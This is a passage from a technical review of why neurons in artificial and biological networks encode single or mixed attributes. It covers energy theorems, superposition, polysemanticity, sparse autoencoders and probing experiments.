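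Every minimum-energy encoding then encodes all the attributes, with at most one per neuron. With k attributes and columns of length d, the minimum energy is (σ² + a²)k²d²/K. Several neurons can still encode the same attribute. Replacing one neuron with four copies, each with half the activation and half the reconstruction weights, changes neither the energy nor K.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the data here are linear mixtures of attributes that each have a limited range. A rotation would be undetectable if the attributes were normally distributed, but such attributes have no lowest value, so no finite bias could keep the activations non-negative.

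The proof of the version published in 2023 did not establish the full result. That version did not require the layer to be a linear function of the attributes, and it required only that the sum of the squared reconstruction weights be finite. Without a fixed sum there is no least energy, because we can shrink all the activations by any factor and enlarge W to compensate. The missing linearity condition was more serious. With more neurons than attributes, some changes in the activations cancel out in the reconstruction. The published proof did not account for these changes, but a network can use them to keep its activations positive with less energy than a constant bias would need. Whittington and colleagues credit Jacob Zavatone-Veth with finding the error.

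Their counterexample uses two attributes spread evenly between −1 and 1. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Four neurons have the activations

max(0, u), max(0, −u), max(0, v), max(0, −v)

Subtracting the second activation from the first gives u, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, so a linear reconstruction can recover both attributes. All four neurons are mixed. Their energy is the average of u² + v², which is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layer with the same K. The first two activations equal |u|/2 + u/2 and |u|/2 − u/2. The shared part, |u|/2, cancels in the subtraction and acts as a bias that is only as large as each input requires. This saves energy because a constant bias has to be large enough for the worst input.

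Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative encoding with K = 4 has less energy than 2/3 in this example. If we replace u and v with e₁ and e₂, each neuron depends on one attribute, and the energy is again 2/3. Once neurons can respond nonlinearly, the mixed and separated encodings therefore have the same energy, and minimising energy no longer favours either.

The same tie occurs for the four pictures. With c and s in place of e₁ and e₂, each picture activates exactly one of the four mixed neurons, so the layer has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, such as red squares. The active neuron outputs √2, so the energy is 2. The separated version has one neuron each for red, blue, squares and crosses. Every picture activates two of these neurons at 1, so the energy is also 2.

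### When some combinations never occur

Independence guarantees that the attributes sometimes take their worst values together. Dorrell and colleagues show that the proof mainly needs those extreme combinations, not full independence. Their network must recover the attributes exactly from a nonnegative linear layer while minimising the energy plus a penalty on the squared weights.

The theorems concern when splitting a mixed neuron into separate neurons with weights of the same size lowers the total mean squared activity. Suppose the two attributes are uncorrelated, have mean 0 and range from −1 to 1, and all weights are 1. The mixed neuron's variance equals the two separate neurons' combined variance, so only the biases matter. If the data fill the whole square, both attributes can be −1 together. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of 2, with a square of 4, while the separate neurons need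 biases of 1 each, with squares adding up to 2, so splitting lowers the total.

Now suppose that the corner near (−1, −1) is missing, so that the sum of the attributes never falls below −1.3. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1.3, whose square is 1.69, and mixing becomes more efficient than keeping the attributes separate. The two are equally efficient at a bias of √2 (about 1.41), where the missing triangle covers only about 4 per cent of the square's area. This comparison assumes that the remaining data are still centred and uncorrelated.

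When all four pictures are equally common, the mixed neuron c + s + 2 has an average squared activation of 6, compared with a total of 4 for separate colour and shape neurons. If blue crosses never occur, c + s is 2 for red squares and 0 for the other two pictures, so it needs no bias and has an average squared activation of 4/3. Separate neurons with weights of the same size have a total of at least 8/3, which they reach with 1 − c, active only for blue squares, and 1 − s, active only for red crosses. The network cannot recover both attributes from c + s alone, but the comparison shows that adding some mixing reduces the total average squared activation.

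The full theorem also takes correlation into account. Shift each attribute so that its mean is 0, and reverse its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest. For two attributes, s₁ and s₂, the least-energy encoding has only single-attribute neurons if and only if

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Here cov is the covariance, the average of s₁s₂. The strength of the weight penalty does not appear in the condition. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for a given strength of encoding, the weight penalty is lowest when the attributes have perpendicular directions, which separate neurons always provide. If the inequality fails for some pair of weights, adding a very weak neuron with those weights reduces the energy and barely affects the weight penalty.

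We can check all the inequalities at once by drawing an ellipse. Plot each data point with s₁ and s₂ as its coordinates, and stretch an imaginary rubber band around the points. The area inside the band is called the convex hull. Then form the table

F = [ (min s₁)²  −cov(s₁, s₂) ; −cov(s₁, s₂)  (min s₂)² ]

and draw the points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. These form an ellipse as long as the covariance, ignoring its sign, is smaller than the product of the two lowest values. Separate neurons are optimal if the ellipse lies within the convex hull, and some mixing is optimal if any of it lies outside.

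For uncorrelated attributes that range from −1 to 1, F gives a circle of radius 1, which fits exactly inside the full square. In the example with the missing corner, the new edge is 1.3/√2, or about 0.92, from the centre, so it cuts through the circle.

The ellipse can stay inside the square even when colour and size are correlated. In the previous section's example, three-quarters of the red objects were large and three-quarters of the blue ones were small. If both colours are equally common, the covariance is 0.5. The ellipse then stretches towards the rarer combinations, small red and large blue, and reaches 1.22 from the centre. The square's corners are 1.41 from the centre, so the ellipse still fits inside and separate neurons for colour and size remain optimal.

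More generally, separate neurons are optimal if the data contain every combination of the attributes' extreme values, however rare some of these combinations are. Picture sets such as dSprites and 3D Shapes contain every combination, so they favour single-attribute neurons. Dorrell and colleagues write the formula for this condition in terms of pairs of attributes, which is not sufficient for three. If the data contain only four of the eight pictures in the first section (the large red square, the small blue square, the small red cross and the large blue cross), every pairing of values from two attributes still occurs, but small blue crosses are missing. A neuron that adds all three attributes (each coded as +1 or −1) then needs a squared bias of 1, while the squared biases of three separate neurons add up to 3. Separate neurons are therefore not optimal here, so the condition has to cover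 combinations of all three attributes.

Recordings from animals provide an informal test of the theorem. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at places that form a regular lattice. In an experiment by Boccara and colleagues, this lattice was distorted towards rewards. In one by Butler and colleagues, rewards rotated the lattice, but the cells still responded only to place. Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether reward and place were independent, but reward and place were correlated in both experiments. Dorrell and colleagues point out that Butler's experiment allowed every combination of reward and place, while Boccara's made some impossible. This fits the theorem, although Dorrell and colleagues already knew both results when they explained them.

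### Assumptions that trained networks may break

The main theorem of Dorrell and colleagues covers only attributes that are single numbers, which excludes circular ones such as orientation. For circular attributes, they prove only that different attributes should have separate neurons if every combination of their values is possible. A neuron may still mix the sine and cosine of the same angle. It is an open question whether mixing different circular attributes would be more efficient if some combinations were missing.

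Shape is a choice between classes rather than a number. Whittington and colleagues have a separate theorem for data made up of equally common classes, only one of which is present at a time. Under conditions similar to those of their second theorem, each neuron in the least-energy layer responds to at most one class. For the shapes in dSprites, this means a square neuron, an ellipse neuron and a heart neuron. But if the layer has to reconstruct every combination of colour and shape as a separate class, the theorem predicts a neuron for red squares, and that neuron mixes colour and shape.

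The theorems also require exact reconstruction, which gives very rare inputs an unrealistic influence. One example in a corner of the square can make separate neurons optimal, even if it is one in a million. A real network may reconstruct that example imperfectly and use less energy on all the others. Dorrell and colleagues show this with a corner that occurs 1 per cent of the time. The layer has separate neurons if errors are penalised heavily enough, and mixed ones otherwise. The theorems also assume that there are more neurons than attributes.

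Ordinary training may not minimise activity energy. Weight decay, a common penalty, applies only to the weights. In the model of Dorrell and colleagues, this penalty is equally low for the aligned layer and the rotated one, since both give the attributes perpendicular directions, so weight decay alone would not favour either. If the energy is the sum of the activations instead of the sum of their squares, a mixed neuron with a bias of 2 has the same energy as two separate neurons with biases of 1. Dorrell and colleagues prove that when the activations are raised to a power above 1, separate neurons remain optimal if all extreme combinations occur. Even with a suitable penalty, the theorems describe only the best possible solution, and training may stop at a worse one.

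The linearity assumption fails even for the five-by-five pictures, because the red value of a corner pixel, which neuron C copied in the previous section, depends on a product of all three attributes rather than a weighted sum. A first hidden layer that receives such pixels cannot recover the attributes just by undoing a linear mixture. The columns of D are also unlikely to be exactly perpendicular and equally long. Whittington and colleagues prove that the columns are approximately perpendicular and equally long for random mixtures of a few attributes into very many measurements. For other mixtures, they give only an informal argument that separate neurons should carry the attributes when the weight penalty is small.

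The assumptions are most plausible for a layer from which the network computes each attribute as a weighted sum, such as the last hidden layer of a network trained to report the attributes. Whittington and colleagues conjecture that earlier layers will separate the attributes only to the extent that the layers' activations are linearly related to them. This agrees with their simulations of deep networks on nonlinear data, in which early layers mixed the attributes and later layers separated them.

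## Why some neurons mix attributes

A layer of single-attribute neurons can save energy, but many trained networks have mixed neurons. As already mentioned, mixing can be more efficient if some combinations of attributes never occur. It can also arise because a layer has too few neurons, because random starting weights place two attributes on the same neuron, or because the task depends on a combination of attributes.

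### Too few neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze many numbers through a narrow layer and recover them afterwards. Each number is the value of a feature, a property that an input either lacks (0) or has to some degree (up to 1). Stripes are an example, since most objects have none. The hidden layer computes h = Wx, and the output is

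x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has one row per neuron and one column per feature. Each column is a feature's direction in the layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to store it. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the researchers made more important.

In the smallest case, two features share one neuron, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The neuron outputs x₁ − x₂, and the network outputs max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

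| Features present | Input | Neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Second only | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network recovers either feature when it appears alone. When both are present, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty input.

Sharing is worthwhile if this rarely happens. Suppose that each feature is independently present with probability p. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the expected squared errors. The shared neuron gets both features wrong with probability p², for a total error of 2p². If the neuron instead stores only the first feature and the network always reports the second as absent, the error is p. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1.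 This comparison slightly favours sharing, because the network could report the second feature's average value instead of 0. The error without sharing would then fall to p(1 − p), and the shared neuron would be better only when p is below 1/3.

Sharing also depends on the ReLU in the output. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum plus a constant, can explain only half the variance of each feature from the shared neuron, however rare the features are. Neither feature is linearly decodable, so a researcher who used only a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the layer had lost them.

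Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features of decreasing importance and about five hidden neurons. When all features were usually present, the network kept the most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. At first the overlapping features formed opposite pairs like the one above. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had neurons. In a separate experiment with two features and one neuron, small changes in importance or rarity could abruptly switch the best solution from ignoring a feature to storing both features in the neuron or using the neuron only for that feature.

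### Dividing up a layer's capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, describe such choices as the division of a limited resource. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature that is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features can also share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, which gives each a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than the number of neurons.

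If extra capacity for one feature would reduce the error more than the same amount for another, the network can improve by shifting capacity to the first. In the best solution, all features that share directions therefore have the same marginal benefit. A feature has a direction to itself if its marginal benefit is above this level even at a capacity of 1, and is left out if its benefit is below this level even at 0.

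Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features with too few neurons. The result depends on the features' kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Features that are usually zero and occasionally large have a high kurtosis. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the network never shares neurons between features with a kurtosis at or below that value. A feature that is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10 has a kurtosis of 10. With two neurons and four such features of importance 2, 1, 1 and 0.3, their formula gives capacities of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

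Colour and shape, coded as +1 and −1, have a kurtosis of only 1. In this model they would never share a neuron, and a layer with too few neurons for both would drop one of them. Individual values are rarer. In 3D Shapes, each object hue appears in one picture in ten, and it appears with a given floor hue in one picture in a hundred. A narrow layer that has to represent every hue separately could therefore use fewer neurons by encoding an object hue and a floor hue in the same one, which would mix the two attributes. Pairing two object hues would cause even less interference, because they never occur together, but the resulting neuron would depend only on object hue.

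### Random starting weights

Some neurons serve several features even when each feature could have its own neuron. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. Their network resembles the one studied by Elhage and colleagues, but it has n features and at least as many hidden neurons, m. It receives only one feature at a time, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations. Mixed neurons then arise as follows:

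1. Each feature starts with random weights to all the neurons.
2. Training enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights grow and small ones disappear, until each feature has a single neuron left, usually the one with its largest starting weight.
3. Two given features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m.
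4. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also activates the other's output, and training removes the smaller weight. If the signs are opposite, the neuron ends up with weights of 1 and −1 and the ReLU keeps the outputs apart, so training has no reason to separate them.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and the signs are opposite half the time. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

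n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this predicts about 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with 256 features and layers between these two sizes followed the predicted trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. In an online discussion of the work, Lecomte says that all trained weights were either 0 or close to 1 or −1. Each feature used just one neuron, which rules out a rotated layer as the explanation.

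The result depends on two properties of the model. First, the hidden neurons can output negative numbers, so one neuron can represent two features by its sign. A ReLU in the hidden layer would prevent this. Second, the two features never occur together during training, so the shared neuron never makes the error in the last row of the table above. If they did occur together, that error would push training towards separating them. Assuming that features never occur together is reasonable for rare, unrelated features, but not for colour and shape, since every object has both.

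Random connections can produce mixed neurons without any training. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of 1,000 neurons with random internal connections, in which 99.9 per cent of the neurons responded to an interaction between the choice made and the phase of the task. Any statistically significant interaction counted, so some could have been weak.

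Noise may also encourage mixing. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) consider dropout that disables a share D of each layer's neurons. Without redundancy, a fraction (1 − D)ᴺ of the information survives N such layers. With error correction, the fraction can remain at 1 − D. For three layers that each lose half their neurons, these fractions are 1/8 and 1/2. Marshall and Kirchner argue that the necessary redundancy spreads information across neurons and so discourages single-feature neurons. But duplicate single-feature neurons also provide redundancy, and Gale and colleagues found more highly selective neurons at high levels of dropout in their survey.

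### Tasks that depend on a combination

Suppose a network has to answer yes to red squares and blue crosses, and no to red crosses and blue squares. With c and s as before (+1 for red and for square, −1 otherwise), it would need weights for which w₁c + w₂s + b is positive for the first two pictures and negative for the others:

- Red square: w₁ + w₂ + b > 0
- Blue cross: −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0
- Red cross: w₁ − w₂ + b < 0
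- Blue square: −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first two lines gives b > 0, and adding the last two gives b < 0, so no such weights exist. Applying an activation function to colour and shape separately doesn't help, because each attribute has only two values, so any function of colour alone is a multiple of c plus a constant. At least one neuron in the last hidden layer must therefore depend on both attributes.

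Two neurons are enough to give the answer when their outputs are added. One, max(0, c + s − 1), is active only for red squares, and the other, max(0, −c − s − 1), only for blue crosses. A neuron that outputs c + s is also mixed, but it doesn't help, because it is itself a weighted sum of colour and shape. The analysis of variance distinguishes the two kinds of mixing, because the interaction between colour and shape accounts for a third of the red-square neuron's variance and none of the variance of c + s.

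In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) make a more general case for nonlinear mixing in the brain. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to our four pictures, and a threshold on a weighted sum of colour and shape can produce 14 of them. Adding a neuron that outputs c·s makes all 16 possible. For the eight pictures with colour, shape and size, separate neurons for each attribute allow 104 of the 256 assignments, and adding neurons for the interactions allows the rest. A layer with many different nonlinear mixtures can therefore serve many tasks without changing for each one.

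Rigotti and colleagues tested whether the brain benefits from this by analysing recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. The neurons responded to varied mixtures of the task's variables. The population still carried information about a variable after the researchers removed individual neurons' selectivity for it. This is possible because two neurons can together determine an attribute that neither is selective for, as in the layer (c, c·s) from the first section.

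Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the dimensionality of the population's activity, which determines how many different assignments a weighted sum can read out. The dimensionality was high when the monkeys responded correctly and collapsed when they made errors. This links nonlinear mixing to performance, although another factor, such as a lapse of attention, could cause both the errors and the lower dimensionality.

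Later studies disagree about how common such mixing is. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the correct turn depended on a combination of memory and vision, the same structure as our red-square example. A relatively small number of neurons that nonlinearly mixed memory and vision represented the correct direction accurately. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both brain areas it examined.

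Neurons may also mix attributes nonlinearly when the task does not require it. According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, mixed neurons can make an encoding more reliable whatever the task. The paper supports this with recordings from monkeys that encoded two independent features in a task where mixing them did not help with the decision itself.

Which neurons count as mixed also depends on the criterion. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* sorts the neurons of a network trained on a colour and motion task into four "mixed" groups. Only one group, with about 21.6 per cent of the neurons, combines the task rule with a colour or motion stimulus. The others include neurons that respond to both red and green, which are two values of the same attribute.

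### Mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition

Neuroscientists use "mixed selectivity" for neurons that respond to combinations of variables, and often reserve the term for nonlinear combinations. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* adopts this narrower meaning because linear mixing lacks the computational advantages of nonlinear mixing. In machine learning, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features. It cites a neuron found by Olah and colleagues that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. A neuron that responds to red squares is mixed, but whether it is polysemantic depends on whether "red" and "square" count as unrelated features, or "red square" counts as a single feature.

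Superposition is a property of a layer rather than of a neuron. Elhage and colleagues use the word for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions:

1. The direction of each feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, meaning that wᵢ·wⱼ is not zero.
2. A single decoder can recover every feature in the set to a chosen accuracy.

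The two definitions can conflict. Two of Lecomte's features that share a neuron meet both conditions, even if the layer has thousands of unused neurons.

Shi and colleagues point out that a list of neuron labels cannot establish superposition. In the first section's rotated layer, both neurons are mixed, but the directions of colour and shape do not overlap. Overlapping directions do imply a mixed neuron when the layer is a weighted sum of the features. The dot product wᵢ·wⱼ of two features' directions multiplies each neuron's weights for the two features and sums the results over all neurons. If it is not zero, at least one neuron has non-zero weights for both.

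### Telling the causes apart

In small networks, a researcher can test for each cause by changing the layer, the data or the task and training again. The models above suggest these results:

| Cause of mixing | Wider layer | Features occur together more often | Task no longer asks about combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Less need to share; none once every feature has room | Sharing becomes less worthwhile | Sharing may continue |
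| Random starting weights | Number of mixed neurons falls as 1/m | Sharing probably decreases | Sharing may continue |
| Task | Mixing continues | Mixing continues | Mixing is no longer necessary |

Retraining the network from a new random start does not distinguish between the first two causes, because in either case it can change which features share a neuron. Several causes may also act at once. For example, a network that needs a red-square neuron may have another neuron that mixes colour and size by chance.

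### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, researchers may still be able to recover them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes in the activations a of a layer and rebuilds them through a much wider layer of latent neurons:

z = σ(Ea + b),  â = Dz + d

E and D are tables of weights, b and d are biases, and σ is ReLU or a rule that keeps only the largest activations. Training minimises the difference between a and â while keeping most latent neurons inactive. Researchers hope that each latent neuron will then correspond to one feature, and its column in D to that feature's direction in the original layer.

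Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a sparse autoencoder can fail to recover a layer's features even when it reconstructs the layer's activations perfectly. In their example, three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own neuron, and the other two share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, so the layer's activations are (0.5, 0.2). An optimal sparse autoencoder recovers the features as (0.5, 0.2, 0). This reproduces the activations exactly, but the strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third is missing. They also prove that recovery becomes exact, and the solution unique up to the order of the features, when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Their analysis leaves out the biases and the usual sparsity penalty.

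Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, find a different problem, which occurs even if the features' directions are perpendicular. If "red" and "square" always appear together and only one latent neuron may be active at a time, a latent neuron for "red" alone leaves "square" out of the reconstruction, while one for "red square" reconstructs both. They prove that requiring one feature per latent neuron can never improve the balance between accuracy and the number of active latent neurons, and often makes it worse. In their simplified model, how much worse it gets depends on how often features occur together, so the mixing comes from the data as well as from the autoencoder's design.

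It is also hard to check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the right features, because nobody knows the true features of a large trained network. Mencattini and colleagues derived conditions that any good measure of mixing should meet, then tested commonly used measures against them on autoencoders for the language models Gemma and GPT-2. None of the measures clearly met the conditions. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

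## Experiments with small networks trained on known attributes, layer by layer

Researchers who generate training data from a short list of attributes can compare every neuron's activity with the attribute values used to make each input. They can also change the data, the task or the training penalties to see what makes single neurons respond to more than one attribute.

### Six attributes and one hidden layer

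Whittington and colleagues tested their energy theorems this way, using a network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons. They generated six independent attributes, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and used a random rotation to turn them into six input numbers. The network had to output six random weighted sums of the inputs. Neither the inputs nor the correct outputs revealed what the attributes were.

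Training minimised the output error plus three penalties: one on negative activations, one on squared activations and one on squared weights. Without the penalty on weights, training could shrink the activations and enlarge the weights to compensate. With all three penalties, the hidden layer split into separate groups of neurons, one group per attribute. Leaving out any one penalty brought back the mixed neurons. The researchers trained each variant from five random starts.

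Because ReLU also sets many activations to zero, the separation might come from sparsity (few neurons being active at once). But when Whittington and colleagues penalised the sum of absolute activations instead, the neurons stayed mixed at every strength they tried. The four pictures from the first section show why. For each picture, the absolute activations add up to 2 in the layer (c, s) but only 1.41 in the rotated layer, so a sparsity penalty favours the rotated layer, where both neurons are mixed. For attributes spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average sums are closer, at 1 and 0.94, but the penalty still favours mixing.

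In another simulation, where each input belonged to one of six classes, a sparsity penalty did give each class its own neurons, like the three original penalties. Only one class is present at a time, so an encoding with one active neuron is both sparse and separated.

### Why early layers can mix what later layers separate

Whittington and colleagues then trained networks with five hidden ReLU layers of 180 to 188 neurons. On the same data, all five layers were axis-aligned. When they cubed every input number and left the correct outputs unchanged, the early layers mixed the attributes and only the later ones separated them.

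Two attributes are enough to explain the difference. Suppose that the inputs are (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Adding them gives √2·e₁, and subtracting the second from the first gives √2·e₂, so a first-layer neuron can isolate either attribute with the right weights. After cubing, and leaving out a constant factor, the inputs are

(e₁ + e₂)³ = e₁³ + 3e₁²e₂ + 3e₁e₂² + e₂³

(e₁ − e₂)³ = e₁³ − 3e₁²e₂ + 3e₁e₂² − e₂³

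Their sum is 2e₁³ + 6e₁e₂², which still depends on both attributes. No other weights remove this dependence, because the e₁²e₂ terms cancel only if the two weights are equal, and the e₁e₂² terms cancel only if they are opposite. Every first-layer neuron that responds to these inputs therefore depends on both attributes. Later layers can isolate e₁, because the network can approximate the cube root of each input by adding up ReLU neurons with different biases, then take a weighted sum of the results.

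Depth alone therefore does not separate attributes. The first layer can separate them if the inputs are just a rotation of the attributes, but if the inputs combine the attributes nonlinearly, the network has to undo that nonlinearity first. Pictures combine them nonlinearly, since a single pixel usually depends on several attributes together.

A generating network should show the reverse order, because the attributes are at its input and the pixels at its output. Its early layers can keep the attributes apart, but they have to be combined somewhere before the picture is complete. The chair generator fits this pattern, with zoom and colour neurons in a fully connected layer and single neurons in later layers that produced clouds and edges. Whittington and colleagues likewise describe mixing as fading towards the output in networks trained on correct answers, and towards the latent layer in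 autoencoders. This implies that mixing would increase from the latent layer to the output in the generating half of an autoencoder. But the evidence for this is weaker than for recognition networks. Whittington and colleagues applied the nonnegativity and activity penalties only to the latent layer of their autoencoders, so their simulations reveal little about how the same penalties would affect the layers that generate the picture.

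### Autoencoders and the 3D Shapes pictures

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so it needs no separate labels. Whittington and colleagues first trained autoencoders with ten latent neurons on 50 random weighted sums of six attributes. They then replaced the weighted sums with the outputs of a small random network, which mixed the attributes nonlinearly. In both cases, the latent neurons separated the attributes only when all the penalties were present. The theorems don't cover the second result, because they apply only to layers that depend linearly on the attributes.

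The network for 3D Shapes had the architecture of a β-VAE with β set to 1, plus a ReLU on the mean of each latent neuron and a penalty on the weights of the fully connected layers in the generating half. It had no separate activity penalty because a VAE's information penalty already grows with the square of each latent neuron's mean.

They scored the networks with the mutual information gap (MIG), averaging over five random starts. Stronger weight penalties gave higher scores, which generally exceeded those of the β-VAEs they trained for comparison. Adding a ReLU also improved the β-VAEs. The modified networks scored high and rebuilt the pictures accurately, whereas on dSprites the β-VAEs with high scores rebuilt them badly because they had stopped using some latent neurons.

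The MIG can be perfect for a layer in which one neuron encodes everything, so it is not ideal for this purpose. The latent traversals give more direct evidence, since each latent neuron mainly changed one attribute of the picture. Mainly changing one attribute is still a weaker condition than the strict definition of a single-attribute neuron.

### Removing combinations from the training data

The attributes in these simulations were independent, so every combination could occur. Dorrell and colleagues tested what happens when some combinations are missing. Each picture had one lit pixel, in one of nine regions with nine positions each. The network had to report the region ("where") and the position within it ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. It had a ReLU hidden layer and penalties on activity and weights.

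When all 81 combinations were equally common, separate neurons encoded "what" and "where". The researchers then changed the training data in three ways: they removed combinations of extreme values (the corners of the nine-by-nine grid of combinations), removed the grid's diagonal, or kept the full range of combinations but made some more common than others, so that the two attributes were correlated. Neurons increasingly mixed the two attributes as more of the corners was removed, but removing the diagonal caused no mixing. Correlation caused less mixing than removing corners did when both changes made the attributes equally dependent on each other.

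It may seem surprising that removing the diagonal is harmless, because the diagonal includes two of the corners. The inequality from the theorems section explains it. If we code each attribute from −4 to 4 and consider a neuron that adds the two with equal weights, separate neurons are better as long as

(lowest sum)² + 2 × covariance > 4² + 4² = 32

| Combinations removed | Lowest sum | Covariance | Left-hand side | Prediction for this neuron |
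|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 | 0 | 64 | Separate |
| The 9 on the diagonal | −7 | −0.83 | 47.3 | Separate |
| The 6 nearest to each of two opposite corners | −5 | −1.88 | 21.2 | Mixed |

Without the diagonal, the combinations next to the missing corners still produce a sum of −7, so a mixed neuron needs almost as large a bias as before. When whole corners are removed, a much smaller bias is enough. Strictly, the inequality applies only to linear autoencoders, and the what-where network is neither linear nor an autoencoder, so the network's results agree with the inequality in pattern but not in exact thresholds.

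Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in two nonlinear autoencoders, one trained on the attributes themselves and the other on Isaac3D, a set of realistic computer-generated images. They trained the second with a method that restricts each latent neuron to a small set of values and penalises the weights heavily. The pattern therefore does not depend on the exact penalties in the theorem.

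A further simulation suggests that only a few of the extreme combinations are needed to keep attributes in separate neurons. A recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at every step, had to track its position in a room and its displacement from a reward. The reward's location was random in some rooms and one of two fixed places in the others. As the share of rooms with fixed reward places grew, position and reward stayed in separate neurons, and the neurons became mixed only when every room was of this kind.

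When the attributes are known, researchers can also study what happens if one is overlooked. In another simulation, a recurrent network kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. When Dorrell and colleagues analysed the neurons as if they knew of only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to both of those two. Similarly, if floor colour in a set of pictures is correlated with wall colour and object colour, a neuron that encodes only floor colour could appear to encode both of the others to a researcher who leaves floor colour off the list of attributes.

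### Attributes that can be decoded from a layer

In many experiments on larger networks, researchers train a probe, also called a decoder, on all of a layer's activations instead of examining single neurons. If the probe succeeds, the layer encodes the attribute, but the encoding may be spread over every neuron, as in the rotated layer.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose weights were still random. Colour was the easiest attribute to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Decoders identified colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On a second set of pictures, they identified shape and texture from the same AlexNet layer more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. Colour was decodable because random weighted sums preserve much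 of the information in a picture, even though a neuron with random weights is very unlikely to depend on one attribute alone.

Accuracy for every attribute then fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers. This matters for interpreting an earlier result in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which applied linear decoders to versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These networks tend to classify pictures by texture more than by shape, but shape was easier to decode than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers (77.9 per cent accuracy against 65.6), so a network can carry information about an attribute that has little influence on its answers. In ResNet-50, just before the final averaging step, texture was easier to decode than shape (80.9 per cent against 66.2).

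Shape accuracy again fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, and the paper suggests that the classification layers remove shape information. But Hermann and Lampinen saw a fall in the same layers before any training, so at least part of the loss may come from the architecture rather than from what the network learned.

*Shape or Texture* (2021) comes a little closer to single neurons by estimating how many of a layer's dimensions encode each attribute. It followed ResNet-50 during training on either ImageNet or a version of it with altered textures. The last of the network's five stages gained shape dimensions during training and lost texture dimensions. This shift was larger and faster with the altered textures. With ordinary ImageNet, the number of shape dimensions in the fourth stage barely rose. The fifth stage had far fewer texture dimensions than the fourth.

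In these counts, as in the simulations on cubed inputs, the later layers change most in favour of what the task requires. The counts do not show that the later layers are axis-aligned. A dimension counted towards shape could still respond to colour, and a layer could have more dimensions counted towards shape even if every dimension mixed attributes.

### Training on many tasks

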